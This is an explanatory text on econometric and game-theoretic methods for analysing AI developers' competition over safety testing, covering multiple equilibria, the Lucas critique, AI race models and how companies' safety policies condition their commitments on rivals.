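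This again requires an exclusion restriction. The rivals' probabilities depend on the same visible conditions that appear in s·β, so the logit may be unable to separate the conditions' effect from the rivals'. It can separate them if some condition directly affects only one firm's payoff. For example, a delay in A's chip deliveries might affect B's decision to publish only by changing what B expects A to do.

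If the firms move in turn, estimation is easier still. Bas, Signorino and Walker (2006), in *Statistical Backwards Induction*, start with the last mover, as one does when solving the game. For the early-release game, the analyst first runs an ordinary logit on B's decisions whether to match A's early releases, to estimate q, the chance that B matches. The analyst then multiplies the variables in A's payoff from leading alone by 1 − q and those in its payoff from being matched by q, and runs a second logit on A's decisions, which now accounts for A's anticipation of B. The usual standard errors for A are wrong because q is an estimate, but resampling the data corrects them.

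### Decisions with later consequences

A developer that tests for an extra month now may have a smaller lead next year, which changes what it and its rivals do then. Such games are *dynamic*, and computing an equilibrium can be nearly impossible even for a fairly simple one. Bajari, Benkard and Levin (2007), in *Estimating Dynamic Models of Imperfect Competition*, found a way to estimate them without computing an equilibrium.

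The analyst describes the market at any moment by its *state*, which for AI might include each developer's computing power and the size of the leader's advantage. In the first step, the analyst estimates what each firm does in each state and how the state then changes. With these estimates, a computer can simulate many possible futures and average a firm's profits over them, giving less weight to later years. This average is the firm's *value*, V.

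The second step is to find payoffs under which no firm could have done better by behaving differently:

V_i(s; σ_i, σ_−i; θ) ≥ V_i(s; σ_i′, σ_−i; θ)

Here s is the state, σ_i is firm i's actual behaviour, σ_−i is its rivals' behaviour, σ_i′ is any alternative behaviour for firm i, and θ is the set of unknown payoffs. The analyst picks the θ that comes closest to satisfying all the inequalities.

Suppose the unknown payoff is what a serious accident costs a developer that now tests for 4 weeks. In the simulations, testing for 3 weeks would add $6 million in sales and cause 0.02 more accidents on average. Testing for 5 weeks would lose $8 million in sales and prevent 0.01 accidents. Since the developer chose 4 weeks, an accident must cost it at least 6/0.02 = $300 million and at most 8/0.01 = $800 million.

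That range may be narrow enough to evaluate a new law. If developers had to pay an extra $600 million for each accident, a fifth week of testing would save the developer between $9 million and $14 million and still cost $8 million. The developer would therefore test for longer, wherever in the range the true cost lies. But this calculation assumes that its rivals don't change their behaviour. To let them respond, the analyst has to compute the new equilibrium, which the estimation method avoided.

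Bajari and colleagues' method can use data from a single market followed over time, so it seems better suited to frontier AI than a method that needs data from hundreds of towns. But the analyst must observe everything in the state, and the firms must have stayed in the same equilibrium the whole time. The method has trouble with unseen conditions that persist, such as a developer's safety culture, which its rivals may know well but an outside analyst may not. It also can't recover payoffs that matter only in situations the firms have avoided. If developers all keep to an informal agreement because they fear retaliation, the data may contain nothing about how bad the retaliation would be. Economists have nevertheless estimated dynamic games for industries such as cement and computer chips.

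### A fine and two equilibria

Some games have more than one equilibrium. Take two developers that each either test thoroughly or cut their testing, with these invented payoffs (A's first):

| | B tests thoroughly | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| A tests thoroughly | 5, 5 | 1, 4 |
| A cuts testing | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B is thorough, A gets 5 from being thorough and 4 from cutting. If B cuts, A gets 1 from being thorough and 3 from cutting. Each developer does best by doing what the other does, so there are two stable outcomes. Both can test thoroughly, or both can cut, even though both would be better off testing thoroughly. (In a third equilibrium, each chooses at random and is thorough two-thirds of the time.)

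Now suppose the regulator fines any developer that cuts its testing. If the fine is less than 2, a developer whose rival cuts still gets more from cutting than the 1 it would get from testing thoroughly, so both outcomes remain equilibria. If the fine is more than 2, cutting gives a developer less than thorough testing whatever its rival does, so the only equilibrium is for both to test thoroughly.

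Suppose both developers have been cutting their testing, and they keep doing so when the regulator tries fines of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Someone who extends the trend would predict that a fine of 2.5 also has no effect, but it would lead both developers to start testing thoroughly.

A structural model can represent this jump, but the analyst still has to find where it occurs. The failure of the small fines shows only that a developer gains at least 1.5 more from cutting than from being the only thorough developer. The true gap is 2, but the developers would have behaved the same way if it were 20. The analyst has to estimate the size of the gap from other evidence, such as periods when thorough testing was cheaper.

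The small fines have an effect that doesn't appear in the data. Without a fine, a developer will be thorough only if it thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that its rival will be. With a fine of 1.5, a one-sixth chance is enough. A credible announcement by one developer that it will be thorough might then lead the rest of the industry to be thorough too, although it would have failed without the fine.

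A fine of more than 2 on A alone would also be enough. A would test thoroughly whatever B did, and B's best response would be to test thoroughly too. Difference-in-differences would give an estimate of zero, since both developers changed together. Repealing the fine might not undo its effect, because both testing thoroughly is an equilibrium even without a fine. Two countries with the same developers and the same law could have different outcomes because one once had a tougher law.

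### Estimating when the equilibrium is uncertain

When there are several equilibria, the payoffs don't determine how likely each outcome is, so the analyst can't just choose the parameters that make the observed choices most likely. One solution is to assume a rule for how firms select an equilibrium, for example that they always settle on the one best for them all. *Estimating Discrete Games of Complete Information* (2022) warns that such assumptions may be wrong if they are made only for convenience. In the example of the fine, this assumption would rule out the outcome where the industry is stuck cutting its tests.

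Another solution is to study something that all the equilibria have in common. If a town can support only one of two identical dentists, we may not know which one will open, but we know that one will. This approach fails when firms differ, since a market might support either one large firm or two small ones. It also fails in the example of the fine, where the two stable outcomes have nothing in common.

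*Identification and Estimation of a Discrete Game of Complete Information* (Bajari, Hong and Ryan, 2010) computes all the equilibria and combines exclusion restrictions with a technique called *identification at infinity*. This technique looks for conditions so extreme that one player's choice is certain. For example, a developer that can't get any chips won't release a model, whatever its rival does. The rival then has no one to respond to, so its behaviour reveals what it gains from acting alone. The analyst can then use more ordinary periods to estimate how facing a rival changes that payoff. Finding enough extreme cases is difficult.

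The econometrician Elie Tamer showed in 2003 that analysts can also leave the selection open and accept a range. Ciliberto and Tamer (2009), in *Market Structure and Multiple Equilibria in Airline Markets*, extended this to games with several different firms. For any outcome y, it must be true that

P(y is the only equilibrium) ≤ P(y happens) ≤ P(y is an equilibrium)

Suppose there are 100 markets like the one in the example of the fine, but with varying payoffs. Under one set of parameters, thorough testing is the only equilibrium in 30 markets, cutting is the only one in 20, and both are equilibria in the other 50. The share of markets with thorough testing must then be between 30 and 80 percent. The analyst keeps these parameters if the actual share is 60 percent and rejects them if it is 90 percent. The estimate consists of all the sets of parameters that the analyst doesn't reject.

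Now suppose a fine leaves 45 markets where thorough testing is the only equilibrium, 45 where both outcomes are possible and 10 where cutting is the only one. The share with thorough testing could be anywhere from 45 to 90 percent, so the analyst can't say whether the fine would raise it from its current 60 percent. But for the share to fall, some markets would have to switch from thorough testing to cutting even though the fine had made cutting less profitable. If the analyst rules that out, which is a modest assumption about equilibrium selection, the range narrows to 60 to 90 percent.

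Ciliberto and Tamer applied their method to 2001 data on 2,742 airline routes. They found that large airlines affected their competitors' profits differently from low-cost carriers, a difference that can produce equilibria with different numbers of firms. They also used the model to predict that repealing the Wright Amendment, a law that restricted flights from Dallas Love Field, would increase the number of routes served from that airport.

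### When a new rule changes what firms know

Laws come with impact assessments, press coverage and speeches. *A Decomposition Approach to Counterfactual Analysis in Game-Theoretic Models* (Canen and Song, 2020) points out that firms can use this new information to coordinate, so a policy may lead them to a different outcome even if it hardly changes their payoffs. An analyst who assumes that firms know only what they knew before the law could miss this change.

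The analyst can allow for firms' unobserved information with *Bayes correlated equilibrium*, a concept from the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris. The definition uses an imaginary mediator who privately recommends an action to each firm. A pattern of recommendations is a Bayes correlated equilibrium if no firm would gain by disobeying, given its recommendation and whatever else it knows. A traffic light works similarly, since a driver who sees green expects the others to see red and has no reason to stop. Bayes correlated equilibria include everything firms might do with additional information, so the analyst doesn't need to know which forecasts or rumours each firm has heard.

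With a fine of 1 in the example, the developers might both test thoroughly after a favourable report from the regulator and both cut testing after an unfavourable one. Depending on how often the reports are favourable, they could test thoroughly anywhere from never to always, so the model gives no useful prediction. With a fine of 2.5, thorough testing has the higher payoff whatever the rival does. No information about the rival could then make cutting worthwhile, so the model predicts that both developers will always test thoroughly. An analyst who is confident of the payoffs can therefore predict the effect of the larger fine even if they know very little about what the developers know.

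Most cases fall in between, and the ranges can be wide and hard to compute. Canen and Song's shortcut is to take the relationship between market conditions and firms' choices before the policy and apply it to the conditions that the policy would create. This requires that the new information not reveal the private information rivals already had, and that firms keep selecting among equilibria in the same way. If the new conditions are within the range of past experience, the method gives a single number. Otherwise it gives an interval, which widens as the data become less relevant. Canen and Song tested the method on the 2014 repeal of the Wright Amendment and found that it predicted well. A universal rule on AI developers would be much further from past experience than that repeal was.

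### The Lucas critique

Solving a game again under a new rule makes sense only if the estimated parameters stay the same when the rule changes. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that many of the relationships economists relied on would change when policy changed, an argument now known as the *Lucas critique*. Forecasters had measured how unemployment moved with inflation and used the result to predict what would happen if a government deliberately chose higher inflation. Lucas objected that workers and firms would come to expect the inflation and act differently, so the old relationship would no longer hold.

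It applies to the slope b, which describes behaviour and not what developers want. Suppose each developer would choose 4 weeks of testing if it had no rival, and loses (c/2)(s_A − 4)² by departing from that. It also loses (k/2)(s_A − s_B)² by differing from its rival, perhaps because customers compare the two. A penalty on short testing is worth t to the developer for each extra week. Its best response is then

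s_A = (4c + k s_B + t)/(c + k)

When c and k both equal 1 and t equals 6, this becomes 2 + 0.5 s_B + 3, which is the best response in the market with complements. The slope of 0.5 is k/(c + k), so it depends on the cost of departing from 4 weeks and on how much customers care about the comparison.

Extending the same penalty to B changes neither c nor k, so b stays at 0.5 and the prediction of 6 weeks still holds. But if the universal rule comes with a public testing laboratory that halves c, b rises to 2/3, the direct effect of the penalty rises from 3 weeks to 4, and the universal effect is 4/(1 − 2/3) = 12 weeks. An analyst who knew only b and r would still predict 6 weeks, while one who had estimated c and k, and knew how the laboratory would change c, could correctly predict 12.

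How much of the game the analyst has to estimate depends on the rule. Canen and Song trace this idea back at least to the economist Jacob Marschak, who saw in 1953 that a researcher may not need a complete structural model to predict the effect of a particular policy. Here, b and r are enough to predict the effect of simply extending the penalty, but not the effect of the penalty and the laboratory together.

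In the dynamic model of Bajari and colleagues, the structural parameters are the firms' profit functions, the weight they give to future profits, the distribution of their private shocks and how current actions affect the next period's state. The firms' behaviour in each state is not a structural parameter, because it is expected to change with the rule. A penalty would normally alter only one known part of the profit function, but other AI rules could alter more. If followers catch up partly by copying what leaders publish, a rule that restricts publication would slow them, and an analyst who used their old rate of progress would overstate how quickly a leader's advantage disappears. A government safety certificate could make customers stop comparing developers' tests, which would change k. If the game has several equilibria, a rule may also change how developers select one, even if it leaves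 every payoff the same.

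## Reasoning from game-theoretic models without estimating them

There is little data for estimating game-theoretic models of frontier AI, so theorists often rely on comparative statics instead. They work out only which way the equilibrium moves when a penalty or the number of firms changes.

A solved model can show that an effect is possible, which is enough to refute a claim that it can't happen but not enough to establish that it is happening. The model also shows which conditions make the effect positive or negative, and so what a regulator should measure first.

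Researchers usually trace formal work on AI races to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which showed how the value of finishing first can lead developers to neglect safety. Later models reach quite different conclusions, depending on who moves when, who suffers from an accident and who gets paid for preventing one.

### A safety floor that makes a product less safe

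*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for one use, such as summarising doctors' notes. The regulator first sets a minimum safety level for one or both firms. The firms then agree on how to split the revenue. The developer brings the system to safety level β₀, and the specialist can raise it to β₁. If either firm withdraws, both get nothing.

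In the simplest version, the developer's payoff is

δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

and the specialist's is

(1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of final safety, δ is the developer's share of that revenue, and c₀ and c₁ set the costs. The squares mean each further step in safety costs more than the last.

If r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the two firms split the revenue equally, then without a rule the developer's best choice is to invest 0.25. The specialist adds another 0.25. The product reaches a safety level of 0.50, and each firm earns 0.1875.

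Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.40 and requires nothing of the developer. The direct effect is zero, because the product is already at 0.50 and the specialist would change nothing if the developer kept investing 0.25.

But the developer can now invest nothing and leave the specialist to reach 0.40 alone. The specialist would then earn 0.20 − 0.16 = 0.04, which is still better than not taking part. The developer would get half of 0.40, or 0.20, at no cost, which is more than the 0.1875 it earns by investing. So it stops investing, and the product's safety falls from 0.50 to 0.40. Before the rule, the developer would have earned less by investing nothing, because the specialist would have added only 0.25 and the developer's half would have been 0.125.

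| Floor on the specialist's product | Developer's effort | Specialist's effort | Final safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

A floor of 0.40 raises the regulated firm's effort by 60 percent but makes the product less safe. Researchers who studied only regulated firms would therefore conclude that the rule worked.

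In this example, floors between 0.375 and 0.50 backfire. If the developer gets only a fifth of the revenue, the range narrows to between 0.45 and 0.50. Laufer and his co-authors prove that, with quadratic costs and safety as the only attribute, some floor below the unregulated level backfires whenever both firms get a share of the revenue. In simulations, they also find that floors can backfire when the firms invest in performance as well as safety.

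Regulating both firms can help everyone. With floors of 0.50 for the developer and 1.00 for the finished product, and the same equal split, each firm earns 0.25 instead of 0.1875. The firms need the rule because they couldn't rely on each other's promises to invest this much. Once the developer had invested 0.50, the specialist would earn most by adding only 0.25, which would leave the developer with 0.125.

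The size of the drop in safety depends heavily on how the firms share revenue. In the paper's worked example, the firms negotiate the split after seeing the rule, and a floor of 0.49 lowers safety only from 0.50 to 0.49. If they negotiate the same way under a floor of 0.40, they maximise their joint profit by giving the developer slightly less than 40 percent. At that share the developer prefers to keep investing, and safety stays at 0.50. The larger drop therefore requires a split that doesn't adjust to the rule, for instance because a long contract fixes it.

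The paper has since appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Laufer says in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that the model doesn't measure any existing law. He compares the problem to a law that makes restaurants inspect their ingredients but places no requirements on suppliers, who may then relax their own checks.

### More firms, and more resources for each

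A rule can also change how many developers compete and what resources they have. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm decides once how to divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of being first, while safety lowers the chance that AGI leads to a catastrophe, which they call "doom". Doom harms every firm, whichever one causes it.

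In the model, dividing the same total resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Each firm expects to gain from AGI if the number of firms is below a critical level, but above that level each expects to lose and races anyway. Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a firm would suffer any catastrophe even if it dropped out, so it may as well try to win.

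Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the chance of doom changes sign at the critical number of firms. A small invented version of the race shows how this can happen. N firms share a pool of resources P equally, and firm i puts a share s_i of its resources into speed. If firm i wins, the chance of doom is also s_i. Winning safely is worth 1 to the winner, and doom costs every firm 1. With a discount rate of ρ, firm i's expected payoff is

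(P/N)[s_i(1 − s_i) − Σ s_j²] / [ρ + (P/N) Σ s_j]

where both sums include firm i. Let ρ be 10 percent a year. If all resources went into speed, AGI would take ten years on average in a poor industry and one year in a rich one.

| Number of firms | Each firm's expected payoff once AGI arrives (poor industry) | Chance of doom, poor industry | Chance of doom, rich industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 22.5% | 14.5% |
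| 2 | 0.13 | 24.3% | 22.1% |
| 3 | 0 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 5 | −0.11 | 25.5% | 27.3% |

With one or two firms, AGI is worth having on average, and the main drawback of taking more care is a longer wait for it. Extra resources shorten the wait, so firms take more care. With five firms, holding back is worthwhile partly because it delays an outcome that is bad on average. In an industry with ample resources, that outcome comes soon anyway, so firms gain less by holding back.

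In this version, risk depends on the share of resources a firm spends on speed. If risk depended instead on the total amount spent on safety, extra resources would reduce risk in somewhat more crowded industries too. A regulator considering limits on computing power would therefore want to know whether a developer with twice the computing power needs twice the safety work.

According to UChicago Harris, the model also implies that if one company can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and safely, its competitors should slow down too. In that case, safety efforts are strategic complements, so difference-in-differences would understate the effect of a partial rule that acted as such a commitment.

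### Racing and restraint over time

In a model of a race where each developer decides only once, nobody can slow down now and speed up later if a rival cheats. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) allow for this in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. They wrote it after Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for developers to slow down while safety research catches up. They ask when profit-seeking firms would slow down in this way without a government's help.

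Two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which stands for progress in safety research or society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. If the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms face a risk of disaster, which would permanently end their profits. Before a disaster, each firm's profit grows at a rate of α for each unit of its own progress and shrinks at a rate of β for each unit of its rival's, where α is larger than β.

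Suppose the firms start level at the threshold, and the risk is a constant λ per year whenever either firm is above it. If both firms keep pace with safety forever, each is worth

1/(r − g(α − β))

times its current annual profit, where r is the discount rate. If both race forever, each is worth

1/(r − (α − β) + λ)

The table uses invented values. r and α are each 10 percent a year, β is 6 percent, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed.

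| Yearly risk above the threshold | Value if both keep pace with safety | Value if both race | What the firms may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.5 | 14.3 | Race |
| 3% | 12.5 | 11.1 | Race or keep pace |
| 6% | 12.5 | 8.3 | Keep pace |

At 1 percent, the extra profit from racing is worth the danger to both firms. At 3 percent, both would do better by keeping pace, but racing is still an equilibrium. If one firm races, the risk is the same whether or not the other pauses, so the other would lose money by pausing without reducing the risk. At 6 percent, a firm with a large enough lead would slow down even if its rival kept racing, because the leader alone determines the risk until the rival catches up. Racing everywhere is then no longer an equilibrium.

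Voluntary restraint is possible because each firm can see the other speed up and respond at once, so neither gains a lead by cheating. Fudenberg and Koh show that restraint is harder to sustain if new capabilities stay hidden until deployment. This is an argument for requiring developers to disclose what their internal models can do.

The same example suggests a danger in regulating only one developer. Suppose that at a 3 percent risk both firms are keeping pace voluntarily, and a new law forbids A from going above the threshold. B can now race without A racing in response. Racing alone is worth about 16.7 times B's current profit, and keeping pace is worth 12.5 times, so B races. Even if perfectly enforced, the law would then have exposed both firms to a disaster they had been avoiding. At a 6 percent risk, B would keep pace anyway, because racing alone would be worth only 11.1 times its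 current profit.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. Firms that also cared about harm to the public would find restraint easier to sustain.

### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by defecting whatever the other side does, even though both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for the research organisation RAND, applies this description to AI. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

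The blog post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that this is wrong if the danger is large enough. In its game, two sides, A and B, each choose to race or pause. Winning with a safe system is worth W, and losing to a rival's safe system is worth −W. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. Whoever builds the system loses control of it with probability q, in which case both sides get −H. If neither builds it, both get 0. In the table, W is 10 and H is 90.

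| Choices | A's payoff | If q is 5% | If q is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A races, B pauses | (1 − q)W − qH | 5 | −10 |
| A pauses, B races | −(1 − q)W − qH | −14 | −26 |
| Both race | −qH | −4.5 | −18 |

At 5 percent, A does better by racing whatever B does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 percent, A still prefers to race if B does, but prefers to pause if B pauses. This is a *stag hunt*, a game in which cooperation is an equilibrium if each side trusts the other to cooperate. The game changes at q = W/(W + H), which is 10 percent here. How bad it is to lose the race doesn't affect this threshold, because A can't lose to a rival that has paused.

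According to the post, Amodei and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of 10 percent or more for such an outcome. But the threshold depends on how much the sides value winning, and one commenter says that value could equal or exceed the harm from doom. If the two are equal, the threshold is 50 percent.

A stag hunt can also be nearly as hard to escape as a prisoner's dilemma. A will pause only if it thinks B's chance of pausing is greater than (1 − q)W/(qH), which is 44 percent when q is 20 percent and 81 percent when q is 12 percent. So when q is just above the threshold, each side needs to be almost sure that the other will pause. The post accepts that verification and assurance are the hard part.

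*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. It models the race as a question of when to invest under uncertainty, and finds what it calls a "suicide region", in which firms invest and deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by it. It concludes that even a shared existential danger won't restrain them. Settling the dispute would require knowing whether a developer would stop if it were confident its rival would. Seeing firms race at an expected loss wouldn't be enough, because the stag hunt also has an equilibrium in which both race and each expects −18.

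The value of q may itself depend on whether both sides race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a race leaves less time for safety research and makes tests for danger less useful, because developers under competitive pressure are less able to stop when a test finds danger. Suppose q is 5 percent if one side builds alone and 20 percent if both race. If B races, A gets −18 from racing and −14 from pausing, so it prefers to pause. But if B pauses, A prefers to race, which gives it 5. This is a game of *chicken*. In its stable outcomes, one side races and the other pauses, and each side would like the other to be the one that pauses. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, similarly argues that going fast isn't clearly good even for a selfish developer.

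The type of game determines what a rule needs to do. A rule that covers every developer has to impose penalties in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a stag hunt, reliable inspections could be enough. In chicken, a rule that covers only some developers might lead one side to yield without stopping the other.

### When competition makes products safer

In all these race models, safety mainly slows a developer down. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) instead studies everyday errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice. In its setup, one provider sells an AI model to several competing firms, which lose reputation or face penalties when accidents happen.

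The provider first chooses how much to invest in safety, then bargains with each firm over fees. Next, the firms choose their own safety investments and, finally, how much to sell. More safety investment reduces accidents, which lowers a firm's cost per sale and lets it take customers from its rivals.

Tsoy's profit formula can be used to work out an example. Suppose two firms sell partly interchangeable products and each earns 57.6. Either can spend 9 on safety training that lowers its cost per sale from 0.40 to 0.36. (The formula's substitutability parameter is 0.5 and the market has 1,000 customers.)

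| | B invests | B doesn't invest |
|---|---|---|
| A invests | 56.5, 56.5 | 59.3, 55.1 |
| A doesn't invest | 55.1, 59.3 | 57.6, 57.6 |

Each firm does better by investing in safety, whatever the other does, although both would earn more if neither invested. This is a prisoner's dilemma too, but here rivalry pushes firms towards safety. Tsoy finds that the firms that use the model generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may invest too little, because the fees don't fully compensate it for the benefits it creates.

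Minimum safety standards raise investment in Tsoy's model whether they apply to the provider or to the firms, although strict standards could slow adoption or drive the provider out. Tsoy says regulation backfires in Laufer and colleagues' model because of its simplified costs and its treatment of competition and bargaining. The timing of the bargaining may be part of the explanation. Tsoy's provider invests before it negotiates its fees, so a provider that invests less has less to offer its customers, whereas Laufer and colleagues' developer agrees on its share before deciding how much to invest.

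### Why the models disagree

The models give their firms different reasons to care about safety.

| Model | Who pays for an accident | How a firm gains from safety | Prize for being first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laufer and colleagues | Not modelled | Revenue rises with the product's safety | No |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Every firm | A lower chance of doom | Yes |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Both firms | Profits last longer | No, but being ahead raises profit |
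| Tsoy | The firm whose product causes it | Lower costs and more sales | No |

A firm that pays for its own accidents has a reason to prevent them whatever its rivals do. If an accident at one firm harms all of them, each firm bears only part of the harm it causes, and that part shrinks as the number of firms grows. Liability law can make the responsible firm pay for more of the harm, but only if the firm still exists. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that private liability can still help by deterring unsafe deployment in advance, since the failures that cause smaller accidents could also cause the largest ones.

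Customers' willingness to pay for safety doesn't always solve the problem. In Laufer and colleagues' model, revenue rises with every safety improvement, but the developer can still profit from a floor that makes someone else do the work. Rewarding safety works better if the reward goes to the firm that provides it.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that competition can lead firms to deploy too early or too late. An advantage for the first mover can lead them to deploy too early, especially when their technologies are similar. But firms may also wait too long, because each wants to learn from its rivals' experiments without taking the risk itself. A rule that delayed the first release would help with premature deployment but might worsen excessive waiting.

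These models apply to different parts of the industry, so they don't always conflict. A hospital buying note-taking software may well demand evidence of safety, as Tsoy's model assumes, while the company that built the underlying system is racing for a prize that has little to do with hospitals. Analyzing a law that covers both the software and the underlying system would require more than one model.

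### Are the conclusions built into the assumptions?

A sceptic can object that a theorist who wants competition to look dangerous only has to assume that the winner gets a large prize and everyone shares the harm. Even those assumptions may not determine the result. *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025) studies another dangerous contest for a prize and finds that the danger requires at least two competitors, but that adding more makes them less reckless. A year later, Polborn co-wrote the paper in which more firms make the race to AGI riskier. A regulator can't infer much about the effect of adding competitors when two reasonable models disagree on its sign.

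The objection is right about any single model used as a forecast, but it is weaker against using several models to find out which facts matter. Investigators can look into whether a developer's contracts adjust when it cuts its safety work, who pays when its product causes harm, and how soon its rivals learn what it has built. They can learn from the theoretical results why the answers matter.

Researchers can also test comparative statics, as Carrubba, Yuen and Zorn urged, and several of these predictions would help distinguish the models. When a weak safety standard applies only to companies that adapt AI models, Laufer and colleagues' model implies that the upstream developer may cut its own safety work, while Tsoy's model implies that safety investment rises. A test has to measure the upstream developer's effort, because the regulated companies' effort could rise under either model.

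A merger or a new entrant would provide evidence about how the number of competitors affects the race to AGI. If a well-funded developer split into two and total resources stayed the same, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model predicts that a larger share of those resources would go to speed, while Polborn's earlier model suggests that the extra competitor would make the others less reckless. A researcher would have to separate the effect of the split from the effect of whatever caused it, such as a disagreement over safety.

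Fudenberg and Koh's model can be tested when one developer is ahead and its models are riskier than current safety methods can handle. In their equilibrium with restraint, the developer that is behind keeps racing until it catches up, while the leader may pause. If the leader keeps going at full speed, that is evidence that the developers are in the racing equilibrium or that the leader thinks the risk is low. Earlier disclosure of internal capabilities should make restraint easier to sustain, but if firms all decide once, at the same time, disclosure during the race can't change their choices.

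AI companies' public support for regulation is weak evidence for one model over the other. Companies can gain from a rule that binds both layers in Laufer and colleagues' model, and from a rule that reduces the pressure to race in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. A developer might lobby for a universal rule for either reason, or to burden smaller competitors.

Confirming the direction of an effect doesn't show how large it will be. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) begins to address size through *calibration*, which means choosing plausible values for a model's parameters instead of estimating them from the firms' own choices. It calculates how much of the hurdle to racing is due to discounting, how much to the danger each firm imposes on others, and how much to the contest between them. These results are only as reliable as the chosen values, and one of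 the hardest to choose is how much a developer changes its behaviour when its rivals change theirs.

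## How strongly AI developers respond to one another

The reliability of an ordinary comparison of regulated and unregulated developers depends mostly on the slope b, the number of weeks of testing a developer adds for each extra week its rival tests. If b is between −0.05 and 0.05, the difference-in-differences estimate is within about 10 percent of the effect of a universal rule, so interference hardly matters in practice.

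Strong responses make the estimate much too small or too large, and can give it the wrong sign if one developer responds much more than the other. Suppose a leader ignores its follower, but the follower adds 1.5 weeks of testing for each extra week at the leader. A rule that applies only to the leader and directly adds 3 weeks of testing there then adds 4.5 weeks at the follower. The difference-in-differences estimate is −1.5 weeks, so the rule seems to have reduced testing. Applying it to both companies would actually add 3 weeks at the leader and 7.5 at the follower.

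The evidence on b comes from what companies have promised, the order in which they acted in 2026, and laboratory games. It is more informative about the sign of b than about its size.

### What companies have promised to do if their rivals act

Two leading developers have written conditions about rivals into their safety policies. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, has an appendix of commitments related to competitors in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February. OpenAI's similar *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes a line about rivals that drew criticism (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

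| Company and condition | Response |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, if it has a clear lead | Delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
| Anthropic, if all its relevant competitors can show that they have contained the risk | "Meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors", and delay until it can |
| Anthropic, if a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make "a significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily delay |
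| OpenAI, if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards" | "We may adjust our requirements" |

All of these fit strategic complements. Anthropic promises to do more if its rivals do more, and OpenAI reserves the right to do less if a rival does less (provided that overall risk doesn't increase, according to The Decoder). Anthropic's promise about having a lead fits because a rival that tests for longer falls further behind, which gives Anthropic more room to delay.

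But a written condition shows only that a company intends to respond, not how much. "A significant effort" could mean a slope of 0.05, in which case an ordinary comparison would be nearly right, or 0.8, in which case its estimate would be far too low.

Anthropic's promise to match its competitors also has a threshold, so a single slope cannot describe it. Suppose Anthropic has four relevant competitors and a law brings three of them up to the required standard. The promise would still not require Anthropic to do anything, so a researcher would record no response. Extending the law to the fourth competitor could then oblige Anthropic to delay a model. The promise also has little bearing on ordinary product releases, because it covers only "highly capable" models. In version 3.0, that means roughly a model that can compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

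The same policy lists measures that Anthropic expects to keep whatever other companies do, such as its existing safeguards against helping people make chemical and biological weapons. If Anthropic follows the policy, its value of b is zero for those safeguards and positive for some delays.

Anthropic's reasons for rewriting the policy may be better evidence of rivalry than the clauses themselves. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain that the old policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It added that this situation "has not yet arisen". So Anthropic says it loosened a commitment because of what it expected rivals to do, and a researcher looking for a rival's move just before the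 change would find none. (A looser commitment is also convenient for a company with products to sell, so the stated reason may not be the whole reason.)

These clauses can change quickly. Version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, keeps the commitments about competitors but adds that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*), so it may drop its clause about rivals.

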